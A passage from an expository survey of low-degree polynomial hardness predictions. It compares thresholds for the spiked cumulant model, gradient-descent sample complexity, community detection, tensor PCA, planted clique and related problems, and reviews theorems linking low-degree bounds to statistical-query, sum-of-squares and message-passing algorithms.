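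Among two-point distributions, a random sign best matches the moments of a Gaussian. Among three-point distributions, the best match is the one on 0, √3 and −√3 from the example on coordinate degree. It matches five moments, so the threshold for three clusters of this kind is about d³ samples. For d = 1,000, that is a billion samples, although exhaustive search needs only a constant multiple of 1,000.

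Researchers use this problem as a template for hardness results because other statistical problems can contain such a hidden direction. For example, *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) uses it for estimating a mean from contaminated data, and *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) uses it for robust estimation of means and covariances.

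Most of the lower bounds concern strong separation. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the first bounds that cover every test comparing a low-degree polynomial with a threshold. If A matches the first m moments, where m is even, and n is below about d^(m/4), then every such test with degree up to a small power of d has a total error of at least 0.89. This result does not yet help with the spiked cumulant model. A random sign matches three moments, so the largest even m is 2, and the theorem covers only sample sizes below √d, where no test can succeed.

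They also show that the exponent m/4 cannot be improved for all distributions A. Their example gives A a small probability, about d^(−m/4), of taking a value slightly above d^(1/4). Samples with this value are noticeably longer than typical noise samples, so a test can look for them. The test needs only about d^(m/4) samples, and a polynomial of degree about log d can carry it out.

Diakonikolas and colleagues present the example as a case where threshold tests need fewer samples than the low-degree prediction of about d^(m/2), but the low-degree bound they compare it with does not apply. That bound gets weaker as the chi-squared distance between A and a Gaussian grows. This distance is the variance of the likelihood ratio for a single sample with a known direction, and it is infinite for their A because A takes one exact value with positive probability. For the random-sign model with β =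 10, the distance is only f(1) − 1 = 0.93.

Sum-of-squares algorithms face a similar barrier. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) considers a distribution A that matches the first k − 1 moments of a standard Gaussian and meets some mild conditions. It proves that with fewer than about d^(k/2) samples, sum-of-squares algorithms of degree up to about √(log d) cannot certify that pure noise contains no direction along which the data follow A.

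### Neural networks and random features

Székely and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn from this few samples. They trained networks on equal numbers of noise and planted samples to classify single samples as one or the other. A classifier that beats guessing on new samples can also be used to test a whole data set, by training it on some of the samples and counting how many of the rest it labels as planted.

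The networks had two layers and 5d hidden units with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Székely and colleagues compared them with random features, which uses the same architecture but keeps the first layer at its random starting values and fits only the output layer. The two tasks were a Wishart spike with β = 5 and a cumulant spike with random signs and β = 10. For each task they tested several dimensions d, with the number of training samples proportional to either d or d². Training took 50 passes through the data for the Wishart task and 200 for the cumulant task. The results are averages over 10 runs.

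| Task | Method | Samples proportional to d | Samples proportional to d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishart, β = 5 | Neural network | learns | learns |
| Wishart, β = 5 | Random features | close to guessing | learns, but less well |
| Cumulant, β = 10 | Neural network | does not learn | learns |
| Cumulant, β = 10 | Random features | does not learn | close to guessing |

The trained networks thus matched the low-degree thresholds on both tasks. When a network learned a task, some of its hidden units also aligned with the spike. Even a classifier given the spike would correctly label only about 70% of the Wishart samples and 71% of the cumulant samples.

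Székely and colleagues attribute the failure of random features to the limited range of functions they can represent. Earlier theory suggests that random features can learn only linear functions when the number of samples is proportional to d, and at most quadratic ones with d² samples. The best low-degree test is quadratic for the Wishart task but has degree 4 for the cumulant task. For the Wishart task with a number of samples proportional to d, a calculation from statistical physics closely predicted the accuracy of random features.

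The reported network accuracies are slightly optimistic because they use early stopping, which picks the best moment during training. With 5d hidden units, a few also start fairly close to the spike by chance, but Székely and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated the experiments with every unit's starting overlap set to 1/√d. More fundamentally, simulations in moderate dimensions can agree with a d² threshold but can't establish the exponent.

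They found a similar contrast in a simple model of images, where the non-Gaussian signal lies in many directions instead of one. The task was to distinguish these images from Gaussian data with the same covariance. In 20 dimensions, networks whose first layer moved less during training needed more data. The network whose first layer moved least had not learned the task after training on 20,000 samples.

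### How many samples gradient descent needs

Later theoretical work studies how many samples stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training neural networks, needs to find the spike. In the online version, each step uses one fresh sample, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. In the simplest case, SGD trains a single unit with a weight vector w of length 1. The overlap α between w and the spike starts at about 1/√d.

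Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) showed in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that online SGD on the whitened random-sign model needs about d³ samples. The signal starts at fourth order, so each step of size η increases the overlap α by only about η·α³. Starting from 1/√d, the overlap needs about d/η steps to reach a constant size. Each step also moves α at random by about η, which adds up to about η√n over n steps. To keep this below the starting overlap of 1/√d, η can be at most about 1/√(nd). Since n must be at least about d/η, it must be at least about d·√(nd), which means n ≥ d³.

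FastICA, the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis, does worse from a random start. Ricci and colleagues proved that it needs about d⁴ samples to find the spike in one step. In their simulations, it made no progress with d² samples per step but succeeded within a few steps with d⁴. Auddy and Yuan proposed a better starting point that reduces the requirement to about d².

SGD can also succeed with about d² samples if the loss is smoothed by replacing its value at w with an average over directions far from w. This strengthens the weak signal near the starting point. Ricci and colleagues proved that smoothing works if the training objective is the fourth power of the projection, which measures the fourth cumulant directly. With the objectives FastICA normally uses, smoothed SGD still needs about d³ samples.

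The table summarises these results for the random-sign model, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples needed | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 10^3 |
| Smoothed SGD with the fourth-power objective | d² | 10^6 |
| Online SGD | d³ | 10^9 |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 10^12 |

The networks of Székely and colleagues learned with a number of samples proportional to d². This does not contradict the d³ result for online SGD, because those networks had many units and used each sample up to 200 times, whereas online SGD uses each sample once. In 100 dimensions, 200 passes through d² samples amount to two million sample presentations, more than the d³ = 1,000,000 of the online theory.

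Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) proved that a simple denoiser with one hidden unit also needs about d³ samples to find the cumulant spike. If the data also contain a covariance spike, and the latent variables of the two spikes are positively correlated, the number of samples needed is only proportional to d, up to logarithms. This requires the denoiser's starting overlaps with the two spikes to have the same sign. The result doesn't conflict with the low-degree bound, because the correlation adds a term to the covariance that involves both spikes, so methods based on variance can detect the cumulant spike.

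Larger networks learn in the same order. Bardone and colleagues trained a standard denoising network on small photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on the photographs and on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, so it was not yet using higher-order correlations. In *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), Bardone and Goldt trained two-layer networks on data with a signal in the mean, a covariance spike and a cumulant spike. The networks learned the three signals in that order, with long plateaus in between. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports that networks also learn cumulants from low to high order on a more flexible data model.

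Real images are not white, and this seems to reduce the number of samples needed. When Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on patches of photographs, it made no progress with 2d samples but found non-Gaussian directions with 2d², far fewer than the d⁴ their theory requires. They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of real images. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, identified another possible reason. They built data in which the signal affects only the Fourier phases, which encode features such as edges. When the data have the same variance in all directions, online SGD again needs about d³ samples. When the variance falls off with frequency as a power law, as it does in natural images, the number drops to nearly d, even though the signal and the noise have the same variances.

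## How well do the predictions match the best known algorithms?

Low-degree polynomials stop working at about the same point as the best known fast algorithms for the spiked Wishart and spiked cumulant models. Wein lists dozens of other problems with similar agreement and calls this agreement one of the main reasons to trust the method's predictions. The table compares six problems, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors except for the block model, where the thresholds are exact.

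| Problem | Signal | Statistical threshold | Low-degree threshold | Best known fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted clique | clique size k | 2 log₂ n | √n | spectral methods and tree counts, √n |
| Block model, two communities | edge probabilities a/n within and b/n across | (a−b)² = 2(a+b) | (a−b)² = 2(a+b) | counting long cycles, (a−b)² = 2(a+b) |
| Tensor PCA with p indices | strength λ | n^(−(p−1)/2) | n^(−p/4) | spectral methods, n^(−p/4) |
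| Planted dense subgraph, n^γ vertices, γ < 1/2 | edge probabilities n^(−α) inside and n^(−β) outside | α = γ | α = βγ | counting a suitable pattern, α = βγ |
| Sparse PCA, k non-zero coordinates | λ = β√(n/d) | √(k/d) | smaller of 1 and k/√d | largest eigenvalue or largest single variance, same |
| Spiked cumulant | samples n | d | d² | degree-4 test, d² |

### Communities in a network

The stochastic block model is the standard model of a network with communities. In its simplest form, each of n vertices joins one of two communities at random. Two vertices have an edge with probability a/n if they belong to the same community and b/n if they do not. Under Q, every pair has an edge with the average probability c/n, where c = (a+b)/2. A vertex has about c edges on average under both distributions, so counting edges does not help tell them apart.

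The signal shows up in cycles. Let σ_i be +1 or −1 according to the community of vertex i. Under Q, an edge indicator has standard deviation about √(c/n), so given the communities, the standardised entry for vertices i and j has mean s·σ_i·σ_j, where s = (a−b)/(2√(cn)). A product of such entries averages to zero over the random communities unless every vertex appears in it an even number of times. The simplest products with a nonzero average come from cycles, because each vertex of a cycle lies on exactly two of its edges.

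There are about n^m/(2m) possible cycles on m vertices, and each adds s^(2m) to the squared advantage. Together they add λ^m/(2m), where

λ = n·s² = (a−b)²/(2(a+b)).

At any fixed degree, patterns denser than cycles add a vanishing amount. The contributions from cycles shrink with cycle length when λ is below 1, so their sum stays bounded, and grow without limit when λ is above 1. λ = 1 is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, named after Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum, who found the same condition for random branching processes in 1966.

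Suppose each vertex has 3 neighbours on average. With a = 5 and b = 1, an average of 2.5 are in its own community and 0.5 in the other, and λ is 4/3. The signed count of cycles of length 10 then shifts by 0.9 standard deviations under Q, compared with 2.8 for length 20 and 35 for length 40. With a = 4 and b = 2, λ is 1/3, and the shift is at most 0.08 standard deviations for any cycle length.

Above the threshold, counting cycles of logarithmic length is enough to detect the signal, but there are far too many possible cycles to check individually. An algorithm can estimate the number of cycles of length m by colour coding. It gives each vertex one of m colours at random and counts only the cycles whose vertices all have different colours. As it extends a path, it records only which colours the path has used, not which vertices. There are 2^m sets of colours, which is a power of n when m is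 proportional to log n.

There is no gap with two communities. Elchanan Mossel, Joe Neeman and Allan Sly proved in a 2015 paper that cycle counts achieve strong detection above the threshold and that no test achieves it below. Gaps appear with more communities. The Kesten–Stigum threshold for k communities is (a−b)² = k(a + (k−1)b), and exhaustive search can succeed below it when k is five or more.

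When a = 0, no edges join members of the same group, so the hidden groups form a valid colouring of the graph with k colours. The formula puts the computational threshold at an average of (k−1)² edges per vertex. An exhaustive search for a valid colouring succeeds above an average of about 2k·ln k, because a random graph with that many edges almost never has one. For 20 colours, the gap runs from about 120 to 361 edges per vertex. In the hard regime of the block model, low-degree bounds hold for polynomials up to a degree nearly proportional to n, and the best known algorithms take nearly exponential time. The predicted time therefore jumps directly from polynomial to nearly exponential at the computational threshold, as it does for a dense Wishart spike.

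### Tensor PCA

In tensor PCA with four indices, the data are an array of n⁴ numbers

Y_ijkl = λ·x_i·x_j·x_k·x_l + noise,

where x is a vector of n random signs and the noise consists of independent standard Gaussians. Under Q there is only noise.

Exhaustive search tries every sign vector v and computes the sum of Y_ijkl·v_i·v_j·v_k·v_l over all entries. In pure noise, each sum has standard deviation n², and the largest of the 2^n sums is at most about 1.18·n^2.5. Under P, the signal adds λn⁴ to the sum for v = x, so the search works when λ is above about 1.18/n^1.5. For n = 100, this threshold is 0.0012, but the search has to try about 10^30 vectors.

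A fast method arranges the same numbers in a matrix with a row for each pair (i, j) and a column for each pair (k, l). The signal becomes a rank-one matrix of size λn², and the largest singular value of the noise is about 2n. As with the Wishart spike, the signal changes the largest singular value of the full matrix once its size exceeds half that of the noise. Here that means λn² > n, so λ must exceed 1/n, or 0.01 for n = 100. The signal strengths that the two methods need differ by a factor of about √n.

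The low-degree calculation depends once more on the overlap between two independent signals. Kunisky and colleagues show that for four indices

Adv_D² + 1 = sum over m from 0 to D of (λ^(2m)/m!) · average of (x·x′)^(4m).

The overlap x·x′ is about √n times a standard Gaussian, whose 4m-th moment is about (4m/e)^(2m). Dividing by m!, which is about (m/e)^m, leaves terms of roughly (5.9·λ²n²·m)^m. The factor of m inside the bracket lets higher degrees make up for a weaker signal. The sum starts to diverge when the degree is on the order of 1/(λn)², so halving λ quadruples the degree needed.

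With p indices, the factor m becomes m^((p−2)/2), and the required degree is

D ≈ (n^(−p/4)/λ)^(4/(p−2)).

For p = 2 the data form a matrix, and the threshold is sharp and doesn't depend on the degree. For p ≥ 3 the required degree rises smoothly as the signal weakens. With p = 4 and n = 10,000, detecting a signal of strength 1/n requires a degree that barely grows with n, a signal ten times weaker requires a degree of about 100, and one a hundred times weaker requires about 10,000. Exhaustive search also stops working at roughly this last signal strength, and its running time of 2^n matches a degree of n.

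Known algorithms follow the same curve. In 2019, Wein, Ahmed El Alaoui and Cristopher Moore proposed a family of such algorithms based on the Kikuchi free energy from statistical physics. When each data entry has four indices, the algorithm builds a matrix with one row and one column for every set of ℓ indices. If exactly four indices belong to only one of the sets S and T, the matrix entry in row S and column T is the data entry at those four indices. Otherwise it is 0.

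Each row has about Δ = ℓ²n²/4 non-zero entries. The signal produces an eigenvalue of λΔ, and noise alone produces eigenvalues of at most about √(2Δ·ℓ·ln n). The signal stands out when

λ > √(8·ln n/ℓ)/n, or equivalently ℓ > 8·ln n/(λn)².

The matrix has about n^ℓ rows, so the algorithm takes time n^O(ℓ). The required ℓ matches the low-degree prediction for D up to constant and logarithmic factors, over the whole range from polynomial to exponential time.

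The logarithm matters when λ = c/n for a small constant c, since ℓ must then grow with log n and the running time is no longer polynomial. *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (Li, 2025) removes the logarithm. For every fixed c > 0 and every number of indices p ≥ 3, its algorithm achieves strong detection at λ = c·n^(−p/4) in polynomial time, with an exponent that depends on c.

Li's polynomial adds up products of data entries in which every index appears exactly twice, like the cycles in the block model. In a graph, the only connected pattern of this kind on K vertices is the cycle. With three or more indices per entry, the number of such patterns grows faster than exponentially in K, so the algorithm can make up for a weaker signal by counting more kinds of pattern. The polynomial's degree nearly matches the 2019 lower bound. Kunisky and colleagues had conjectured this smooth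 trade-off between signal strength and degree from the low-degree calculation six years before the algorithm existed, so the match is a stronger test of the method than agreement with a known threshold.

Some other ways of predicting hardness fail on this problem. Approximate message passing, an iterative method from statistical physics that is often the best known fast algorithm, needs λ of about n^(−1/2). With four indices and n = 100, this is ten times the signal strength that the spectral method needs.

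### Dense subgraphs

In the planted dense subgraph problem, counting patterns explains the threshold α = βγ for groups smaller than √n. Ignoring constants, a pattern with l vertices and m edges appears about n^(l−βm) times in the background and n^(γl−αm) times inside the group. A pattern useful for detection is rare in the background and common in the group, so its ratio m/l must lie between 1/β and γ/α. Such a ratio exists exactly when α < βγ.

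For example, let β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and α = 0.2. The ratio of edges to vertices must then lie between 1.25 and 1.5. A five-vertex cycle with two extra edges has a ratio of 1.4, so it works. In a graph of a million vertices, these formulas give about 0.0003 expected copies in the background and 4 in the group.

The low-degree method also gives a threshold for recovery, where the task is to find the group's members. Fu and Sohn (2026), in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*, prove that for groups smaller than √n it is again α = βγ, which settles a question open since 2022. For a larger group of k vertices, with edge probabilities q₁ inside and q₀ outside, recovery by low-degree polynomials becomes possible at

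e·(k²/n)·(q₁−q₀)²/(q₀(1−q₀)) = 1.

Fu and Sohn also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds almost all members above this threshold. Counting edges detects the group of 60,000 in a graph of a million vertices at q₁ = 0.501, but recovering its members requires q₁ of about 0.505. The method thus gives different thresholds for detection and recovery, and the best known algorithms for each task match them.

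### Missing upper bounds

The comparison also needs low-degree upper bounds, which are proofs that some low-degree polynomial succeeds in the easy regime. If low-degree polynomials failed on both sides of a threshold, their failure on the hard side would be no evidence that the problem is hard there. A fast algorithm for the easy regime can't replace such a proof, because it may not correspond to any low-degree polynomial.

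Wein counts a problem as a success even if this half is missing, provided that the known results are consistent. In 2025 he listed gaps in two of the most basic problems:

- For planted clique, nobody had written down a proof that degree O(log n) suffices at k = ε√n, or that degree O(log² n) suffices in the hard regime.
- For sparse PCA, the missing proofs were that degree O(log n) suffices when λ > 1, and that a degree of order k²/d suffices below that.

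He thought these proofs would be tedious but not all difficult. Kunisky and Mao have since supplied the first one. For every fixed ε > 0, they give a signed count of small connected graphs that has degree below log n and strongly separates P from Q at k = ε√n. They also show that other signed counts strongly separate P from Q in the hard regime, at k = n^(1/2−ε). The planted clique calculation implies that these counts must have degree at least about (log n/log log n)².

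The wider form of the conjecture, which predicts specific running times beyond polynomial, has less support than the prediction of where polynomial-time algorithms stop working. Wein knew of no low-degree upper bound that matched any of the slower algorithms on his list, which includes those for tensor PCA and sparse PCA. In both problems the advantage diverges at the right degree, but proving an upper bound also requires bounding some polynomial's variance under P. Li does this for tensor PCA, but only at signal strengths where polynomial time is enough.

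### Which problems enter the comparison

Wein lists problems that have a gap and whose known algorithms fit the prediction. He separately discusses problems where a fast algorithm beats low-degree polynomials, such as noiseless systems of equations. The length of the list therefore does not measure how often the method would be right on a randomly chosen problem.

Small changes in a problem can also decide whether it has a gap. Huleihel compares two ways of planting a star with k edges. One adds the star's edges to a random graph and leaves all other edges in place. If the average degree is constant, a test that looks for a vertex with at least k edges works once k is well above log n/log log n. Random graphs already contain many smaller stars by chance, so this version has no hard regime.

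The other rule also deletes all other edges among the star's vertices. If the background edge probability is 1/2, the outer vertices of the star then form a clique in the complement of the graph, which has an edge wherever the original graph has none. Detection is then as hard as for planted clique and has the same gap, whereas there is no gap under the first rule.

The problems on the list are not independent tests either. Most combine independent noise with a highly symmetric signal, and several are variants of planted clique. Some are also linked by proofs, such as those that derive the hardness of sparse PCA from that of planted clique. If the method is right about planted clique, its success on sparse PCA is weaker evidence than success on an unrelated problem would be.

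The early successes were also not strictly predictions, because the thresholds had been proposed before the low-degree method existed. Physicists proposed the Kesten–Stigum threshold as the computational limit of the block model in 2011, and the √n barrier for planted clique dates from the 1990s. In 2019, Kunisky and colleagues reported that the method had so far always reproduced widely believed results. This shows that the method agrees with what researchers already believed, which could have been wrong.

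The best known algorithms may also be improved on. Researchers may search less for fast algorithms where a low-degree bound predicts that none exist, so a wrong prediction could keep matching the best known algorithms. New predictions also keep appearing. In October 2026, *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* proved that polynomials of slightly more than logarithmic degree fail on the testing problems it studies, but it relied on a conjecture to conclude that fast algorithms fail too.

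Planted clique has had the longest search, and Kunisky and Mao's algorithms of September 2026 leave its √n barrier in place.

Within the easy regime, however, Kunisky and Mao cast doubt on a suspected barrier. In 2015, Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari had an algorithm that could find cliques as small as 0.607√n, and they asked whether this was the limit for algorithms that run in time close to n², the size of the input. Kunisky and Mao's algorithm reaches 0.332√n in the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. Many researchers expect this time to fall to nearly n², in which case 0.607√n is not a limit. The low-degree method gives no prediction here, because polynomial degree does not distinguish n² from n³ running time.

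## Which algorithms does a low-degree bound provably rule out?

On its own, a bounded advantage rules out only strong separation by low-degree polynomials and some threshold tests. A match between the bound and the best known algorithms proves nothing about undiscovered ones. Stronger conclusions need further theorems, which now exist for some kinds of data and some families of algorithms.

### Lists of bits

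The strongest theorem comes from Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*. It covers lists of n bits under four conditions:

- Under Q, the bits are independent, and each equals 1 with the same fixed probability, such as 1/2.
- P stays the same under every permutation of the bits.
- The advantage Adv_D is at most δ for some degree D of at least (C/ε)·log n, where C depends only on the probability in the first condition.
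- Each bit of the planted data is independently resampled with a fixed probability ε.

The total variation distance between Q and the noisy version of P is then at most a constant times (δ + 1/√n)/ε². This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and the smallest possible sum of error probabilities is 1 minus it. (The theorem's wording applies δ to the squared advantage, but the proof needs it for the advantage itself.)

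For lists of bits, if the advantage goes to zero, no test does better than guessing, even with unlimited computation. The low-degree conjecture is therefore true for such data in a stronger form than Hopkins stated, at least when the advantage vanishes. A vanishing advantage is also never evidence of a statistical-to-computational gap here, because detection is impossible.

The proof uses the fact that permutations leave only one useful number, the count of ones. Let y be this count, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under Q. The Krawtchouk polynomials K₁, K₂, … are an orthonormal family for y, similar to the Hermite polynomials for a Gaussian. The variance of the likelihood ratio is the sum of the squared means of the K_ℓ under P, and resampling multiplies the mean of K_ℓ by (1−ε)^ℓ. Hsieh and colleagues split the sum at ℓ = (4/ε)·log n:

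1. The bound on the advantage makes the terms below the split small.
2. The noise shrinks the terms above the split by a factor of at least n⁴. But rare events under P could make these terms exponentially large to begin with.
3. To prevent this, the proof discards planted data with |y| above 2√(log n), which is about 7.4 standard deviations for a million bits. The low-degree moments of y nearly match those under Q, so such data have probability at most about δ/n.
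4. Each remaining value of y has probability at least of order n^(−5/2) under Q, which limits the whole sum before noise to order n³. After the noise, the high terms add at most about 1/n.

The noise is essential. Let P be the uniform distribution over lists of a million bits in which the number of ones is a multiple of 100. Low-degree polynomials have almost exactly the same means under P and Q, because under Q the count spreads smoothly over a range much wider than 100. Yet a test that checks whether the count is divisible by 100 always detects P and has a false alarm rate of only 1%. Resampling a tenth of the bits typically shifts the count by about 220, which makes the remainder after dividing by 100 random and the test useless.

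Graphs behave differently because a graph without vertex labels still contains much more information than a single number. The noisy planted clique problem with k = n^0.4 has a vanishing low-degree advantage, but exhaustive search still detects the clique. Even the weaker conclusion that no polynomial-time test succeeds can fail for graphs, as later counterexamples to the conjecture show.

### Gaussian vectors and matrices

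The proof for bits does not carry over to real-valued entries, because permuting them preserves the whole sorted list of values. Hsieh and colleagues instead prove that certain families of statistics fail when the null data are independent standard Gaussians and Gaussian noise is added to the planted data.

For vectors with n entries, the statistics are the symmetric polynomials, which do not change when the entries are reordered. Let k be at most a small constant times log n / log log n. If the advantage is small enough at a degree of order k²·log n, then all symmetric polynomials of degree up to k have nearly the same joint distribution under Q and under the noisy P. For fixed k, the advantage only has to go to zero, but for growing k it must be below about k^(−Ck) for some constant C. The theorem rules out every test that uses only the values of these polynomials, however it combines them.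 P does not have to be permutation-invariant.

For symmetric n × n matrices, a low-degree bound can rule out tests based on a single signed count of a fixed connected pattern, such as the triangle. If the advantage vanishes at a degree of at least log n · log log n, the count has nearly the same distribution under Q and under the noisy P, so no test based on that count alone can distinguish the two.

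Hsieh and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix version of sparse PCA, in which the data are λuuᵀ plus noise and u is a unit vector with n^0.4 non-zero coordinates. Ignoring logarithms, exhaustive search needs λ of only about n^0.2, while known fast algorithms need about n^0.4. For n = 1,000,000, these thresholds are about 16 and 251. At λ = n^0.3, which is about 63, exhaustive search succeeds, but the advantage vanishes, so every signed count of a fixed pattern fails.

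Both proofs compare the Fourier transforms of the two distributions. At low frequencies, the transforms depend mostly on low-order moments, which nearly match. At high frequencies, both transforms are tiny because the added noise smooths the distributions.

The matrix theorem does not cover spectral methods, which correspond to polynomials of degree about log n. The proof is also hard to extend to that degree because it relies on statistics having a smooth, nearly Gaussian distribution. Hsieh and colleagues do not expect statistics such as the sum of the (log n)-th powers of the entries to have such a distribution, even for pure noise.

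### Statistical queries

Another way to rule out algorithms is to link the advantage to a different model of computation. The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced to study learning from noisy data, applies when the data are independent samples. The algorithm chooses a function φ of one sample, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the average of φ with an error that an adversary picks. It never sees the samples themselves. If the true average is p, the error can be as large as the larger of 1/n and √(p(1−p)/n), which imitates the accuracy of an average over n samples. With n = 10,000 and p = 1/2, the answer can be off by 0.005.

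The number of queries stands in loosely for running time, because φ may be any function, even one that takes exponential time to compute, but it can never compare two samples.

Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms are usually proved using the statistical dimension. For two possible signals u and v, let c(u,v) be the average under Q of L_u·L_v, where L_u is the likelihood ratio of one sample when the signal is u. In the spiked Wishart model, c is (1 − β²r²)^(−1/2), where r is the overlap of the two spikes. The statistical dimension for n samples is the largest integer q such that, when u and v are drawn independently, the average of |c(u,v) − 1| conditional on every event of probability at least 1/q² is at most 1/n. A statistical query algorithm that reliably solves the problem at the accuracy of n/3 samples needs about q queries.

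The advantage depends on the same quantity, since ‖L‖² for n samples is the average of c^n. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, by Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020), turns this connection into a theorem. It assumes that functions of very high degree in each of a few samples are useless for detection, which a small amount of noise usually ensures. Under that assumption:

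- If a statistical query algorithm succeeds with far fewer than 2^(k/2) queries at the accuracy of n/3 samples, then some polynomial of degree at most k² in 4nk samples has an advantage above 1.
- If a polynomial of degree k in n samples has an advantage above 1, then for some n′ ≤ n the statistical dimension for n′ samples is at most (2n/n′)^O(k).

When the null and planted distributions have independent entries, or differ only by a shift of Gaussian data, the degree in the first statement improves from k² to O(k).

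The proof amplifies small advantages. Suppose a polynomial of k samples has a tiny advantage and averages to zero under Q over any one of its samples, with the others held fixed. Summing it over all groups of k samples multiplies the gap between the means by the number of groups, but the standard deviation only by the square root of that number, because the terms are uncorrelated under Q. For 1,000 samples and k = 2, the advantage grows by a factor of about 700. So if no polynomial of n samples has a large advantage, such a polynomial of k samples can have an advantage of at most about n^(−k/2). This limits the k-th moment of c − 1, and therefore how often c can be far from 1.

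A low-degree bound thus rules out statistical query algorithms in many noisy problems. The theorem does not make the two kinds of algorithm equally powerful, and there are several differences:

- **Computation on one sample.** If the whole graph counts as one sample, a single query solves planted clique, by asking whether the graph contains a k-clique. A low-degree polynomial cannot compute that answer. Brennan and colleagues restore the comparison by spreading the signal over many weaker samples. For example, 100 graphs can share one planted clique while every other edge appears in each graph with probability 0.993. An edge outside the clique then appears in all 100 graphs about half the time.
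- **Spectral methods.** Query algorithms can need many more samples than low-degree polynomials. According to Wein, they need quadratically more constraints than the best known algorithms in some planted constraint satisfaction problems. They also fall short in tensor PCA, because estimating the largest singular value of a matrix takes more samples through queries than with direct access to the data.
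- **Sharp thresholds.** The statistical dimension loses logarithmic factors. In the Wishart example with d = 1,000 and β = 0.5, it drops below one million at about 150 samples, far below the low-degree threshold of 4,000.

Papers often cite statistical query bounds as evidence that gradient descent and some convex programs fail. Wein points out that the bounds rule out only the standard ways of analysing these methods, because an actual run uses the individual samples.

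### Sum-of-squares

Sum-of-squares algorithms search for proofs that a system of polynomial equations has no solution, using the fact that squares are never negative. For planted clique, the equations describe a clique of size k in the given graph. A degree-s algorithm can use polynomials of degree up to s in its proof and takes time about n^O(s).

To show that such an algorithm fails on a random graph, a proof must construct a pseudo-expectation. This is a rule that assigns a number to every low-degree polynomial in the unknown clique, as if that number were the polynomial's average over cliques of size k, even though the graph contains none. The numbers must satisfy the equations, and the number for every square must be at least zero.

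Pseudo-calibration, which Barak, Hopkins and their co-authors introduced in 2016, derives these numbers from the planted distribution. Each number is a low-degree polynomial of the graph, chosen so that its correlations with other such polynomials match those for a real planted clique. The number assigned to the constant 1 is then the likelihood ratio L with its high-degree terms removed. It must be close to 1 on most random graphs, and its variance under Q is exactly Adv_D², so the proof first requires a small advantage. The proof must also show that squares get non-negative numbers, which is much harder.

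Researchers conjectured that the second requirement holds automatically for a broad class of problems, so that sum-of-squares fails whenever low-degree polynomials do. Nobody had proved this when Wein wrote his 2025 survey. In 2017, Hopkins and several co-authors came close by showing that a successful sum-of-squares algorithm yields a spectral method, with some loss in signal strength. But the spectral method's matrix, whose entries are low-degree polynomials, may have a huge negative eigenvalue as well as the positive one that carries the signal. The negative eigenvalue then dominates the trace of an even power of the matrix, so the usual translation into a polynomial of logarithmic degree fails.

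Sum-of-squares lower bounds usually concern refutation rather than detection. Refutation can be harder, so these bounds need not imply that detection is hard. Proofs by pseudo-calibration, however, more or less contain a low-degree bound for detection. Some versions of sum-of-squares are designed for detection, but no theorem compares them with low-degree polynomials.

Sum-of-squares also handles inputs that an adversary has partly corrupted, where low-degree polynomials are of little use. Wein notes that some researchers consider sum-of-squares bounds much stronger evidence for hardness, but he is not convinced.

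### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing estimates a hidden vector iteratively. Each step multiplies the data matrix by the current estimate, applies a function to each coordinate, and subtracts a correction for the dependence between successive steps. If the functions are polynomials, a fixed number of steps computes polynomials of fixed degree in the data.

Wein and Andrea Montanari proved a converse for estimating a rank-one signal λxxᵀ in a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise. No polynomial of constant degree has a smaller mean squared error than approximate message passing. In this model, constant-degree polynomials therefore fail to reach a given accuracy exactly when message passing does. The theorem concerns recovery, and as of 2025 nobody had extended it to polynomials whose degree grows with n, so it does not cover spectral methods.

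Message passing can also approximately solve some convex optimisation problems on random data, including LASSO, a popular method for sparse regression. This suggests that low-degree bounds apply to those methods too, but Wein describes the link as heuristic.

### The Franz–Parisi criterion

Physicists often explain hardness through the geometry of the possible solutions. An algorithm that improves its guess in small steps may have to pass through poor guesses to get near the hidden signal. The Franz–Parisi potential, from the physics of glasses, describes such barriers as a function of the overlap between two configurations.

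Bandeira and colleagues turned this idea into a criterion for detection. Like the low-degree calculation, it starts from ‖L‖², an average over pairs of independent signals, and removes the contribution of rare, nearly identical pairs. It does this by discarding pairs whose overlap exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that the discarded pairs have probability at most e^(−D). It predicts hardness if the remaining average stays bounded.

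For a signal u plus Gaussian noise, with signal strength λ, the low-degree and Franz–Parisi calculations are nearly equivalent. A pair of signals u and v contributes exp(λ²·u·v) to ‖L‖², and limiting the degree to D cuts off the power series of this exponential after the D-th power. For odd D, the shortened series is never larger than the exponential, so pairs below the cutoff add no more to the low-degree sum than to the Franz–Parisi average. Pairs above the cutoff add at most (D+1)(1+λ²M)^D each, where M is the largest squared length of u, and they are so rare that their total contribution is negligible. A Franz–Parisi bound therefore implies a low-degree bound, with a loss of a logarithmic factor in D. The converse requires the low-degree bound to hold for a slightly stronger signal.

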